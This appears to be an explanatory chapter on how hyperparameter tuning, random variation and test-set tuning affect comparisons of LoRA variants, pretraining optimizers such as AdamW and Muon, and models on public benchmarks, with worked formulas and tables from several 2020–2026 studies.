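By 2026 the question that Melis and colleagues had asked about the LSTM had come up again for LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a narrower task. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns. The layer's output becomes

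h = Wx + (α/r)BAx,

where α is a scaling constant and r is called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain only 65,536 at rank 8. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

Dozens of papers have proposed improvements to LoRA, often reporting large gains. PiSSA, which starts A and B from the largest components of W, reportedly raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by around 10%. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, had a reported gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions. LoFT then reportedly beat DoRA by another 40.0%.

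Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 such papers had tuned plain LoRA, their baseline. They classed 46 as using a fixed learning rate. Some of those 46 had tried two values, but Lee and colleagues counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper had tried at least three for plain LoRA. Only one paper tuned the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step) and compared different ranks.

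They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. In the largest comparison, they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on maths problems at rank 128. At their best learning rates, all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. The top variant, GraLoRA, led the runner-up by 0.02 points. Run-to-run variation alone would probably spread ten equally good methods over about 0.4 points.

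Part of the results for LoRA and PiSSA shows how a fixed learning rate could produce almost any conclusion:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.5% | 38.1% | PiSSA by 16.7 points |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 31.9% | 48.1% | PiSSA by 16.2 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.4% | 49.4% | PiSSA by 1.1 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.3% | 48.4% | LoRA by 0.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 49.6% | 43.8% | LoRA by 5.8 |
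| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 47.1% | 34.4% | LoRA by 12.7 |

PiSSA does best at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁴. A researcher who used the lower rate for both would report that PiSSA is slightly better than LoRA, and one who used the higher rate for both would report that it is clearly worse. When each method uses its own best rate, they differ by 0.2 points.

Lee and colleagues also compared LoRA with four of the variants on three larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters. The gaps between the best scores ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. Small differences by rank remained. For example, with a one-billion-parameter model on maths problems, PiSSA scored up to 1.7 points below LoRA at ranks of 32 or less and 0.3 points above it at rank 256.

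### Why the best learning rates differ tenfold

Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by curvature. Training tries to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error, and near a minimum the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. In one dimension we can write it as ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The slope is λθ, so a training step with learning rate η changes θ to

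θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

If the learning rate η is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature, a single step reaches the bottom. If η is more than 2/λ, each step overshoots so far that θ grows. A bowl with ten times the curvature therefore needs a learning rate one tenth as large. A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and the steepest one limits how large the learning rate can be.

The starting values of A and B affect this curvature. In the simplest case, where the layer is a single number w + ba, changing b by one unit changes the layer by a units. If the loss has curvature c with respect to the layer, it has curvature ca² with respect to b. Since PiSSA starts from the largest components of W, its starting values tend to be large, which increases the curvature.

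On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues measured about ten times as much curvature for PiSSA as for LoRA at the start of training, which matches the tenfold difference in the best learning rate. The match is looser for two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a learning rate only about 18 times lower. The bowl formula applies to plain gradient descent, while these experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam that rescales each step. Curvature at the start also can't explain any difference between LoRA and variants such as DoRA, which begin from the same point. The theory gives a good reason to tune each method separately, but researchers still have to find the best learning rates by experiment.

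### A second study and its exceptions

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached nearly the same conclusion with 20 variants and more than 3,000 experiments. For their main tests on text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. On GSM8K, only LoRA+, which uses different learning rates for the matrices A and B, beat plain LoRA. It scored 75.59% against 75.51%, a difference of one question out of 1,319. On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, two other variants scored marginally higher than plain LoRA.

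At the lowest learning rate, however, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K while LoRA scored 52.8%. LoRA-GA chooses the starting values of A and B from the model's gradients on the new task. He et al. explain that its initial gradients are about 100 times larger than LoRA's, which makes up for a learning rate that is too small for LoRA. Raising LoRA's learning rate has the same effect and removes LoRA-GA's advantage.

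Neither study rules out a variant that beats LoRA. He and colleagues used a single seed and, in their main tests, a single rank. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, a variant they didn't test, whose inventors searched learning rates thoroughly and still reported a gain of about 2%. But both studies found, on different models and mostly different variants, that the typical gain is much smaller than the original papers suggested.

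### When an easier method is worth having

A method that works at most learning rates can be more useful than another with the same best score. Many people who fine-tune a model will try only a few learning rates, so such a method would save them time and computing.

The expected-score method can test this. Lee and colleagues tried LoRA and PiSSA at 13 learning rates on Qwen3-0.6B, including the six in the table above. Someone who picks one of the 13 at random can expect a score of 41.2% with PiSSA and 38.8% with LoRA. With two picks the methods tie at 46.5%, and with three LoRA leads by 48.5% to 48.0%. PiSSA therefore seems easier for a user who can try only one learning rate. But this depends on the range of rates, as Cooper and colleagues warned. Without the four lowest, which an experienced LoRA user wouldn't try, a single pick gives 42.6% with LoRA and 39.6% with PiSSA.

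A lead at one badly chosen learning rate, such as LoRA-GA's 11 points, is therefore weak evidence that a method is easier to tune. Better evidence would be that the method works well across a wide range of settings, or that its good settings still work when the model or task changes. Lee and colleagues found that, for most variants, the best learning rate relative to LoRA's stayed broadly similar across two quite different combinations of model and task. If that holds more generally, a user who knows a good rate for LoRA can guess one for the variant, and vice versa.

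A method can also be robust to changes in one setting but sensitive to changes in another. He and colleagues found that LoRA-GA held up well when they raised the batch size to 256, while LoRA fell from 72.7% to 65.3%. But LoRA-GA dropped from 72.0% to 51.3% when they added dropout, which hardly affected most of the other methods.

Some variants need more memory or time than LoRA, and a user has to weigh that against any tuning they save. In He and colleagues' standard setup, DoRA needed about 75% more memory than LoRA, though a common memory-saving technique can reduce this. The slowest variant, LoRAMoE, took 36.5 hours for a training run that LoRA finished in under five, so a LoRA user could try seven learning rates in the same time.

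## Optimizers for training language models

LoRA and its variants adjust an existing language model. Pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, costs far more, so halving its cost would save a lot of money. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) list ten recent optimizers whose inventors reported speedups over AdamW, the standard one. Nine of the reported speedups were 2× or more. Yet Wen and colleagues could name only one notable large model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose developers had switched from AdamW.

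### What an optimizer does

SGD, the simplest rule for changing a model's parameters, subtracts ηg from each one, where η is the learning rate and the gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, explains that using one learning rate for all parameters hinders training in language models because gradient sizes vary greatly across the model.

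AdamW deals with this by keeping two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square. It changes a parameter θ to

θ − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ.

If one parameter's gradient stays at 10 and another's at 0.001, SGD moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Dividing by √v makes AdamW move both by about η. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter barely moves. The last term, weight decay, shrinks each parameter a little at every step, and λ sets its strength.

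Many alternatives to AdamW, such as Lion and MARS, also compute each parameter's update separately. Matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon, Soap and Kron, treat a layer's weights as a single matrix. The raw update to such a matrix is often large in a few directions and small in the others, and Muon makes it about equally large in all of them.

### What a 2× speedup means

A 2× speedup means that the new optimizer needs half as much training data as AdamW to reach the same loss. To measure this, Wen and colleagues train AdamW on several amounts of data D and fit a curve to the final losses:

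L(D) = αD^(−B) + β.

They then read off how much data AdamW would need to match the rival's loss, and divide by the amount the rival used.

Suppose AdamW's loss is L = 2.4 + 1.2 × D^(−0.3), where D is the number of training tokens (words and word pieces) in billions. AdamW then reaches a loss of 3.30 with 2.6 billion tokens and 3.13 with 5.2 billion. A rival optimizer that reaches 3.13 with 2.6 billion tokens has a speedup of 2×. For a speedup of 1.1×, it only has to reach 3.28 instead of 3.30, and a badly chosen setting for AdamW can easily produce a difference that large.

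Doubts about new optimizers predate these claims. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) tested 15 optimizers on eight fairly small problems, with up to 75 tuning runs for each method and more than 50,000 runs in total. The newer methods did not consistently beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor. Running several optimizers with their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning a single one. Schmidt and colleagues warned that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise". Wen and colleagues cite this study as showing that unequal tuning can account for most of the claimed speedups. That claim goes somewhat further than the study, which did not rerun the inventors' own comparisons.

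### Eleven optimizers, each tuned

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one, two, four and eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, which a widely used earlier estimate puts at about 20 tokens per parameter. They included the larger amounts because developers now often train on much more data than that.

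The researchers tuned one hyperparameter at a time. Starting from values close to those used by each optimizer's inventors, they tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and moved on to the next until no change helped. For AdamW this covered eight hyperparameters. They did the full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale, and for the largest models they extrapolated the best values with a formula. One full search with AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters found no settings that lowered the loss by more than a further 0.003 compared with the extrapolated ones. This kind of search can still miss improvements that require changing two hyperparameters together.

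In one search, a longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On the invented curve above, that drop is equivalent to a speedup of about 1.14×.

The learning rate mattered much more. Many papers on new optimizers had copied their AdamW baseline from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, including its learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW train a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers. In their own setup, Wen and colleagues chose 0.008 for AdamW at a similar model size, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

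No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. For models with up to about half a billion parameters, the matrix-based optimizers were roughly 1.3 times as fast, and those that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2 times. Soap came closest to its published speedup of 1.4 times, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately.

Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate and reported a 2× speedup. But their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. Three of the four people who reported this had helped invent Sophia, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

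The gains also shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon, Soap and NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW that uses Nesterov momentum, were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. With the most data, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten language benchmarks and the Muon model 67.0%. These speedups are measured in training data, not time. A well-written matrix-based optimizer makes each step up to 10% slower, which could cancel a 1.1× gain. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters, but that is almost six times the size of any model they trained.

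More data, by contrast, increased the lead of the matrix-based optimizers. Muon was the best of them with up to four times the standard amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

### Shared settings and unfinished runs

Two optimizers can need very different settings, as LoRA and PiSSA can, so comparing them with the same settings is unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. The formulas suggest that this is because Lion tends to need a lower learning rate. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every parameter by exactly η at each step, while AdamW usually moves it less because noisy gradients partly cancel in m. Weight decay shrinks a parameter by the fraction ηλ per step, so a lower η needs a higher λ to have the same effect. If Lion's learning rate were a sixth of AdamW's, a λ of 0.6 would shrink its parameters as fast as 0.1 does for AdamW.

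Shared settings can also hide a real improvement. Kron performed best with a weight decay of about 0.5 and needed roughly that much to beat AdamW, so anyone who tested it at the customary 0.1 might have dismissed it.

Another mistake is to compare optimizers before training has finished. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A high learning rate makes the parameters keep overshooting, which adds to the loss, so the loss drops quickly as the rate falls and the parameters settle. An optimizer that takes large steps can therefore have a higher loss than another for most of the run but a lower loss at the end. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times while the learning rate was falling.

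Estimating a speedup from the middle of a training curve is risky because the learning rate has not finished decaying. Suppose AdamW has a loss of 3.2 halfway through a run of ten billion tokens. If the researchers had planned a run of five billion, the learning rate would already have come down and the loss might be 3.1. Comparing the unfinished AdamW run with another optimizer's finished five-billion-token run attributes to that optimizer a 0.1 difference that comes from the schedule.

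### A second benchmark with a different ranking

In September 2025, the month the first version of this study appeared, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published an equally laborious comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU hours. They also found that weight decay and a sufficient drop in the learning rate were essential and that several methods could beat AdamW, but their list of those methods differed.

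| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1.2 billion parameters | 720 million parameters |
| Best optimizers | Muon; Soap and Kron with more data | AdEMAMix and MARS |
| Soap against AdamW in long runs | Soap's lead grows | AdamW catches up and overtakes at the largest size |
| Tokens per training step | At least 400,000 | 16,000 to 262,000 for the smallest models, 1 million for the largest |
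| Learning rates for models of 520 to 720 million parameters | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The eleven optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested did not include AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient to AdamW. Pagliardini invented AdEMAMix and also worked on the benchmark that ranks it first, so that benchmark is not neutral. The two teams' results do conflict on MARS, which one team ranks below the matrix-based optimizers and the other ranks above them.

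Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. A gradient is an average over the batch, so its random error falls with the square root of the batch size. The error with 400,000 tokens per step is a fifth as large as with 16,000. AdEMAMix and MARS smooth out noise in the gradients, which should help most when batches are small. Hardware probably led the teams to choose different batch sizes, since Wen and colleagues used 128 chips and only large batches kept them all busy.

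This explanation fits MARS poorly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with their smallest batches, improved as the batches grew, and came second with a million tokens per step. For the larger models, the learning rates look like a better explanation. Semenov and colleagues tuned mostly on shorter runs and smaller models, then reused many of the settings. When they later tried five learning rates on a small model, Soap and their preferred version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest of the five. An even higher rate might have worked better, so the learning rates for the matrix-based methods may have been too low. Wen and colleagues improved Muon's results by giving it a separate learning rate for the part of the model that represents words.

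The teams even disagree about Soap's original paper. Wen and colleagues praise its tuning of the baseline. Semenov and colleagues found that it used default values from popular software for other settings, including a very small weight decay and a learning rate that never fell below a tenth of its peak. With better values for these, AdamW beat Soap in a similar experiment. Both teams can be right, since Soap's inventors could have tuned the learning rate carefully and left the other settings at their defaults. Two careful studies can thus reach opposite rankings, and a reader would need to know the batch size, learning-rate range and run length to tell which applies to a given case.

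Which optimizer does best can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, Lion and Sophia on models with 2.7 billion parameters. They searched 365 settings for each optimizer on small models and transferred the best ones to the larger models. The results were close, but Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion used the least computing time, and AdamW's models did best on language benchmarks.

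### Competing with a fixed tuning procedure

In all these studies, the people who run the comparison do the tuning. AlgoPerf, a competition for training methods, makes tuning part of the entry. Entrants submit a program, and the organisers measure how long it takes to train several kinds of model to a set level of performance on identical hardware. The programs can't change the models, so a win must come from the training method.

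In the external-tuning track, entrants must also submit one search range for each hyperparameter, to be used on every task. The organisers draw five settings from these ranges and count only the fastest successful one. They repeat this five times and take the median. Wide ranges increase the risk that all five settings are bad, but narrow ones may exclude the good settings for some tasks. In the self-tuning track, the program gets no outside help, and any time it spends trying settings counts as training time.

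*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which had 18 entries from ten teams and eight tasks, including speech recognition and translation. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based method, won the external-tuning track and was on average 28% faster than a tuned NAdamW baseline. In the self-tuning track, only Schedule-Free AdamW, which has no planned decline in the learning rate, beat the baseline, by an average of 8%. These averages are rough because no entry reached the target on all eight tasks, and the organisers treated each missed target as if it had been reached just after the deadline.

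The rules don't equalise the work that teams do before they submit. To discourage teams from fitting their settings to the known tasks, the organisers also tested each entry on altered versions of some tasks, which they created after the entries were final. They later recommended dropping these tests because they took a lot of effort and changed the ranking little.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 new self-tuning entries on nine tasks, which now include training a language model. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. AdEMAMix came second, but its entrants had set the extra running average that distinguishes it from AdamW to phase in over 500,000 steps, and no task lasted much more than 113,000. The extra average therefore had little effect, and the runner-up was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the extra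 average finished twelfth overall but was fast on the language model, reaching the target in 27% of the allowed time, compared with 38% for the baseline. Its speed there agrees with the ranking by Semenov and colleagues, who tested only language models.

The organisers also ran four optimizers with 100 settings each on all nine tasks. Each score below is the time allowed divided by the time taken, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better.

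| Optimizer | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% |

Muon was 31% ahead of NAdamW when tuned for each task, but 6% behind when one hyperparameter setting had to be used for every task. With five or fewer settings to try, the best choice on average was DiLoCo, which runs AdamW inside a second, slower loop. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings did very badly, compared with at least 70% for each of the other optimizers. Curves of expected score against tuning budget show the same trade-offs.

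Even entries of the same optimizer could differ widely, with one version of Muon scoring 0.42 and another 0.28. When the organisers changed one thing at a time, they found that better hyperparameters accounted for about 0.11 of the gap. The other 0.03 came from the software framework and a more efficient way of sharing the work between processors.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers, and reports that Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data. By training time, AdamW led on the language models, because the standard Muon code spent more than half of its training time on the optimizer itself. When the researchers could try only one setting, drawn at random from a fixed pool, Muon's expected shortfall was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

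### Large training runs in 2026

Many developers of large models have nevertheless switched to Muon. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that most leading open mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, now use Muon to train their weight matrices. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens.

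Some recent large models still use AdamW. DeepSeek chose Muon for DeepSeek-V4 because it made training faster and more stable, but kept AdamW for several parts of the model, including the first and last layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Nvidia used AdamW throughout to train Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). Hernanz lists its larger successor, Nemotron 3 Ultra, as trained with AdamW too.

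The switch to Muon is only weak evidence against the prediction that its advantage would vanish at seven billion parameters, because hardly anyone trains a model of this size twice to compare optimizers. Companies may also have switched for other reasons, such as saving memory. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, point out that Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

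Better evidence comes from *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), in which Nvidia researchers compared AdamW with two matrix-based optimizers, Muon and Soap, on models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. They report that both consistently beat AdamW and remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. However, they carried learning rates over from one optimizer to another by matching the typical size of the updates. This is more careful than reusing the same learning rate, but it assumes that the best update size is the same for all three optimizers. A separate learning-rate search for AdamW might have narrowed the gap.

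The prediction for seven billion parameters also assumed the standard 20 tokens per parameter. Trinity Large was trained on about 42, or 1,300 if we count only the 13 billion parameters that are active for any one token. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of matrix-based optimizers shrank with larger models and grew with more data. Large training runs now use much larger models and much more data than those experiments, which were too small to show which effect is larger at that scale.

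## Experiments on how tuning changes rankings

The two teams that compared optimizers ranked them differently, partly because they tuned them differently. Other researchers have studied this problem directly by repeating one comparison many times, varying only the tuning, the data or the random seed, and measuring how much the ranking changes.

### A score as one draw from a distribution

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark score as one random draw. The score depends on which examples fall into the test set, the initial parameter values, the order of the training examples and the outcome of the hyperparameter search. Other equally arbitrary choices would have given the same method a different score.

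One study measured how much different sources of variation changed scores on five tasks, including recognising objects in small photographs and judging whether a film review is positive. For each source, the team trained a model 200 times, changing only that source. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the model's random starting values, which are often the only thing researchers vary, generally produced less than half as much variance. Repeating the whole hyperparameter search, with up to 200 trials each time, changed the scores about as much as new starting values did. The combined variation was about as large as the individual improvements published on these tasks.

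A proper estimate of a method's average performance would therefore repeat everything for each score, including the hyperparameter search. With 200 trials per search, 100 scores require about 20,000 training runs. Searching once and then training 100 times with the chosen settings requires only about 300. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, the full procedure took 1,070 hours and the shorter one took 21.

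However, the 100 cheap scores all share the same hyperparameters, so their errors are correlated. If each score has variance V and any two have correlation ρ, the average of k scores has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV.

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρV. At ρ = 0.5, the average of 100 scores has a variance of 0.505V, about the same as the average of two independent scores. Improving the estimate further requires lowering ρ by giving the runs less in common. Every run needs a data split and a seed anyway, so drawing new ones each time requires no extra compute.

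Adding randomness makes an estimate more precise because 100 runs on a fixed split measure how the method does on that split, not how it does in general. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting values, even 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two full repetitions. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task.

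### The probability of outperforming

To compare methods A and B, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B in a single run. Researchers train both methods on the same series of random splits, with the same seeds where possible, and count the share of pairs that A wins. They then redraw the pairs with replacement many times, recompute the share each time and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. The interval decides the matter:

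- If its lower end is at or below 50%, noise could explain the result, and they draw no conclusion.
- If its upper end is at or below 75%, A's advantage is too small to matter.
- If the lower end is above 50% and the upper end above 75%, A is better.

Three invented results show how this works:

| Pairs that A wins | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 (60%) | 43% to 77% | None |
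| 21 of 30 (70%) | 53% to 87% | A is better |
| 180 of 300 (60%) | 54% to 66% | A wins more often, but by too little to matter |

The second row passes even though A won fewer than 75% of the pairs, because the rule only requires that a 75% win rate be plausible. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a 75% win rate means that A's mean score is about one standard deviation above B's.

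The number of runs needed to detect a win rate of γ, with a 5% risk of each kind of error, is roughly

N = (3.29 / (√6 (γ − 0.5)))².

This gives 29 runs for a win rate of 75% but about 180 for 60%. Small improvements are therefore very expensive to confirm.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often different rules for comparing algorithms A and B go wrong. Comparing single runs produced false improvements about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real ones. Comparing averages of 50 runs, and accepting A only if it led by at least as much as a typical published improvement, missed about 90%. The P(A > B) rule missed about 30%, with around 5% false improvements. Comparing averages missed so many mainly because the threshold was about two standard deviations, and a lower one would have missed fewer.

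The rule accounts for luck but, like a significance test, can't detect unequal tuning. It also requires researchers to train both models themselves. If a company offers a model only over the internet, researchers can vary nothing but the test data. Few groups could train a large language model 29 times, or use many seeds in reinforcement learning, where runs are also expensive.

### Tuning everything on the test set

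Textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters on the test set, yet researchers do it in well-known work. The organisers of the language benchmark GLUE withhold its test labels, so researchers often choose settings on the validation set and report their scores on the same data. The developers of BERT, an influential 2018 language model, did this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned on the test set to see how much harm it causes.

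They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs; MNIST-1D, a set of artificial signals; and three GLUE tasks. With eight models on each, they had 40 pairs of model and benchmark. For each pair they carried out 30 runs, and each run had four steps:

1. Draw a new random split into training, validation and test data.
2. Draw 30 random hyperparameter settings, including the seed for the starting values.
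3. Train a model with each setting and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the setting with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compare the test scores of the two.

This required training 40 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 models. Both selection rules were applied to the same 30 models in each run, so any difference in score comes from the rule alone. The test-tuned score cannot be lower than the other score. The two scores were equal in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41% of the MNIST-1D runs, nearly always because both rules led to the same setting.

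Fregonara and colleagues first tuned one model at a time on test data while its rivals kept their validation-tuned scores. In this unfair comparison, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. When the researchers tuned all the models on test data, only two did. The best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

The lower part of the ranking on MRPC shows why. In this GLUE task, models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The scores are averages over the 30 runs.

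| Model | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on test data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| albert-base (4th) | 84.30% | 85.65% | 1.35 |
| mobilebert (5th) | 82.84% | 84.09% | 1.25 |
| electra-small (6th) | 82.54% | 84.12% | 1.58 |
| bert-base (7th) | 82.30% | 83.77% | 1.47 |
| distilbert (8th) | 81.33% | 82.71% | 1.39 |

If we tune only bert-base on test data, it scores 83.77%, which beats the validation-tuned scores of electra-small and mobilebert and moves it from seventh to fifth. If we tune the others on test data too, those two gain about as much, and bert-base is seventh again. Two models can swap only if the gap between them is smaller than the difference between their gains. Mobilebert and electra-small, which were 0.30 points apart and whose gains differed by 0.33, did swap. The other swap was on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, between two models 0.14 points apart.

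The gain for bert-base is about 11 of the roughly 750 sentence pairs in a test set. For 30 equally good settings with independent errors, the formula for the best of n draws predicts a gain of about 2.8 points, nearly twice as much. The actual gain is probably smaller because the settings differ in quality and are tested on the same items.

The gain from choosing settings on test data is luck and doesn't carry over to new data. Fregonara and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. The eight models averaged 86.16% with settings chosen on validation data and 86.12% with settings chosen on test data.

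### How far this reassures

In 35 of the 40 cases, the average gain from test-tuning was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned score. For bert-base on MRPC, one of the five exceptions, the gain was 1.47 points and the standard deviation 1.37. This comparison makes the gain look less harmful than it is, because averaging over runs reduces the noise but not the gain, which is never negative. Over 30 runs, the standard error of the average falls to 1.37/√30 = 0.25 points, while the gain stays at 1.47. Even a gain smaller than the standard deviation can therefore decide a comparison if only one of the models was tuned on the test set.

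Rankings were also almost perfectly preserved in averages over 30 runs, which few papers report. Within a single run, tuning all eight models on the test set reversed the order of an average of 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on MRPC, and 1.0 to 2.5 on the other benchmarks. This is less than the ordinary variation between runs. On MRPC, the rankings from two runs with proper validation disagreed on 7.2 pairs.

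CIFAR-10 provides little evidence on whether tuning changes rankings. Test-tuning raised scores there by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and most neighbouring models were further apart than that. Even when Fregonara and colleagues test-tuned one model at a time, only one of the eight overtook a rival, so a stable ranking under equal test-tuning was to be expected. They acknowledge this and base their argument on the other four benchmarks.

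They also used random search, which doesn't use earlier test scores to choose the next settings. A search that does could fit the test set more closely. Thirty settings is also a small number to try. They tried 100 for only one model, on MNIST-1D with larger test sets, and the gain was still small compared with the run-to-run variation.

The equal tuning budget may matter most. Every model in the experiment got exactly 30 tries, so the gains from luck were similar and nearly cancelled out. In published work, one team may have tried ten settings on the test set and another a thousand. Both could truthfully report that they tuned on test data, but the comparison would favour the second team, just as the simulated language-model system with more candidate versions gained a false lead. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers who tune on test data should disclose it so that others can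 compare their results with results tuned the same way. Readers would also need to know how many settings each team tried.

Even so, the experiment fits earlier evidence. When other researchers collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3 to 15%, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. A benchmark that overstates every method's accuracy can still rank the methods correctly if it overstates them all by about the same amount.

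### One test-tuned model among honest rivals

A fault in a public leaderboard may not affect all entrants equally. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined 22 leaderboards from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a benchmark archive whose test sets, including the labels, are public. The leaderboards cover predictions of how drugs behave in the body, such as whether they damage the liver.

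One experiment compared two versions of a model. The input features and hyperparameters were chosen by cross-validation on the training data for one version and by using the test data for the other. The cross-validated version reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards, and the test-tuned version did so on ten.

| Property to predict | Best rank, honest | Best rank, test-tuned |
|---|---|---|
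| Liver injury | 16 | 2 |
| Breakdown in liver microsomes | 14 | 1 |
| Damage to DNA (Ames test) | 10 | 1 |
| Blocking of a heart ion channel (hERG) | 11 | 6 |
| Share of an oral dose that reaches the blood | 21 | 21 |
| Spread through the body's tissues | 11 | 13 |

Both columns show the best of three development stages, chosen by leaderboard position. Because this choice used the test set, it slightly improved the honest version's result too, and the true difference between the columns may be somewhat larger.

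This agrees with Fregonara and colleagues' result for models tuned alone, but some of the jumps are much bigger. One reason is the search, which added groups of features one at a time and then used earlier scores to choose the next hyperparameters. The test sets are also small, so chance affects the scores more. *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026) lists 475 molecules for the liver injury task, and a fifth of them (95) form the test set. The score on this task is the chance that a model rates a random harmful molecule above a random harmless one. Its standard error is roughly 0.04 if the two classes are about equally common. Test-tuning raised the score from 0.86 to 0.94.

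The third reason is that the organisers split the molecules by their core structure, so the test set contains kinds of molecule that the training set lacks. Settings chosen on the test set may suit those kinds better, in which case part of the gain would carry over to similar molecules. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test data at random from the same pool, so this couldn't happen in their experiment.

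*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) shows that gains on such data can be unreliable even when the search never uses the test set. An automated research loop searched for improvements on 18 of these tasks. It found gains on validation data for 16, but eight of those became losses on test data.

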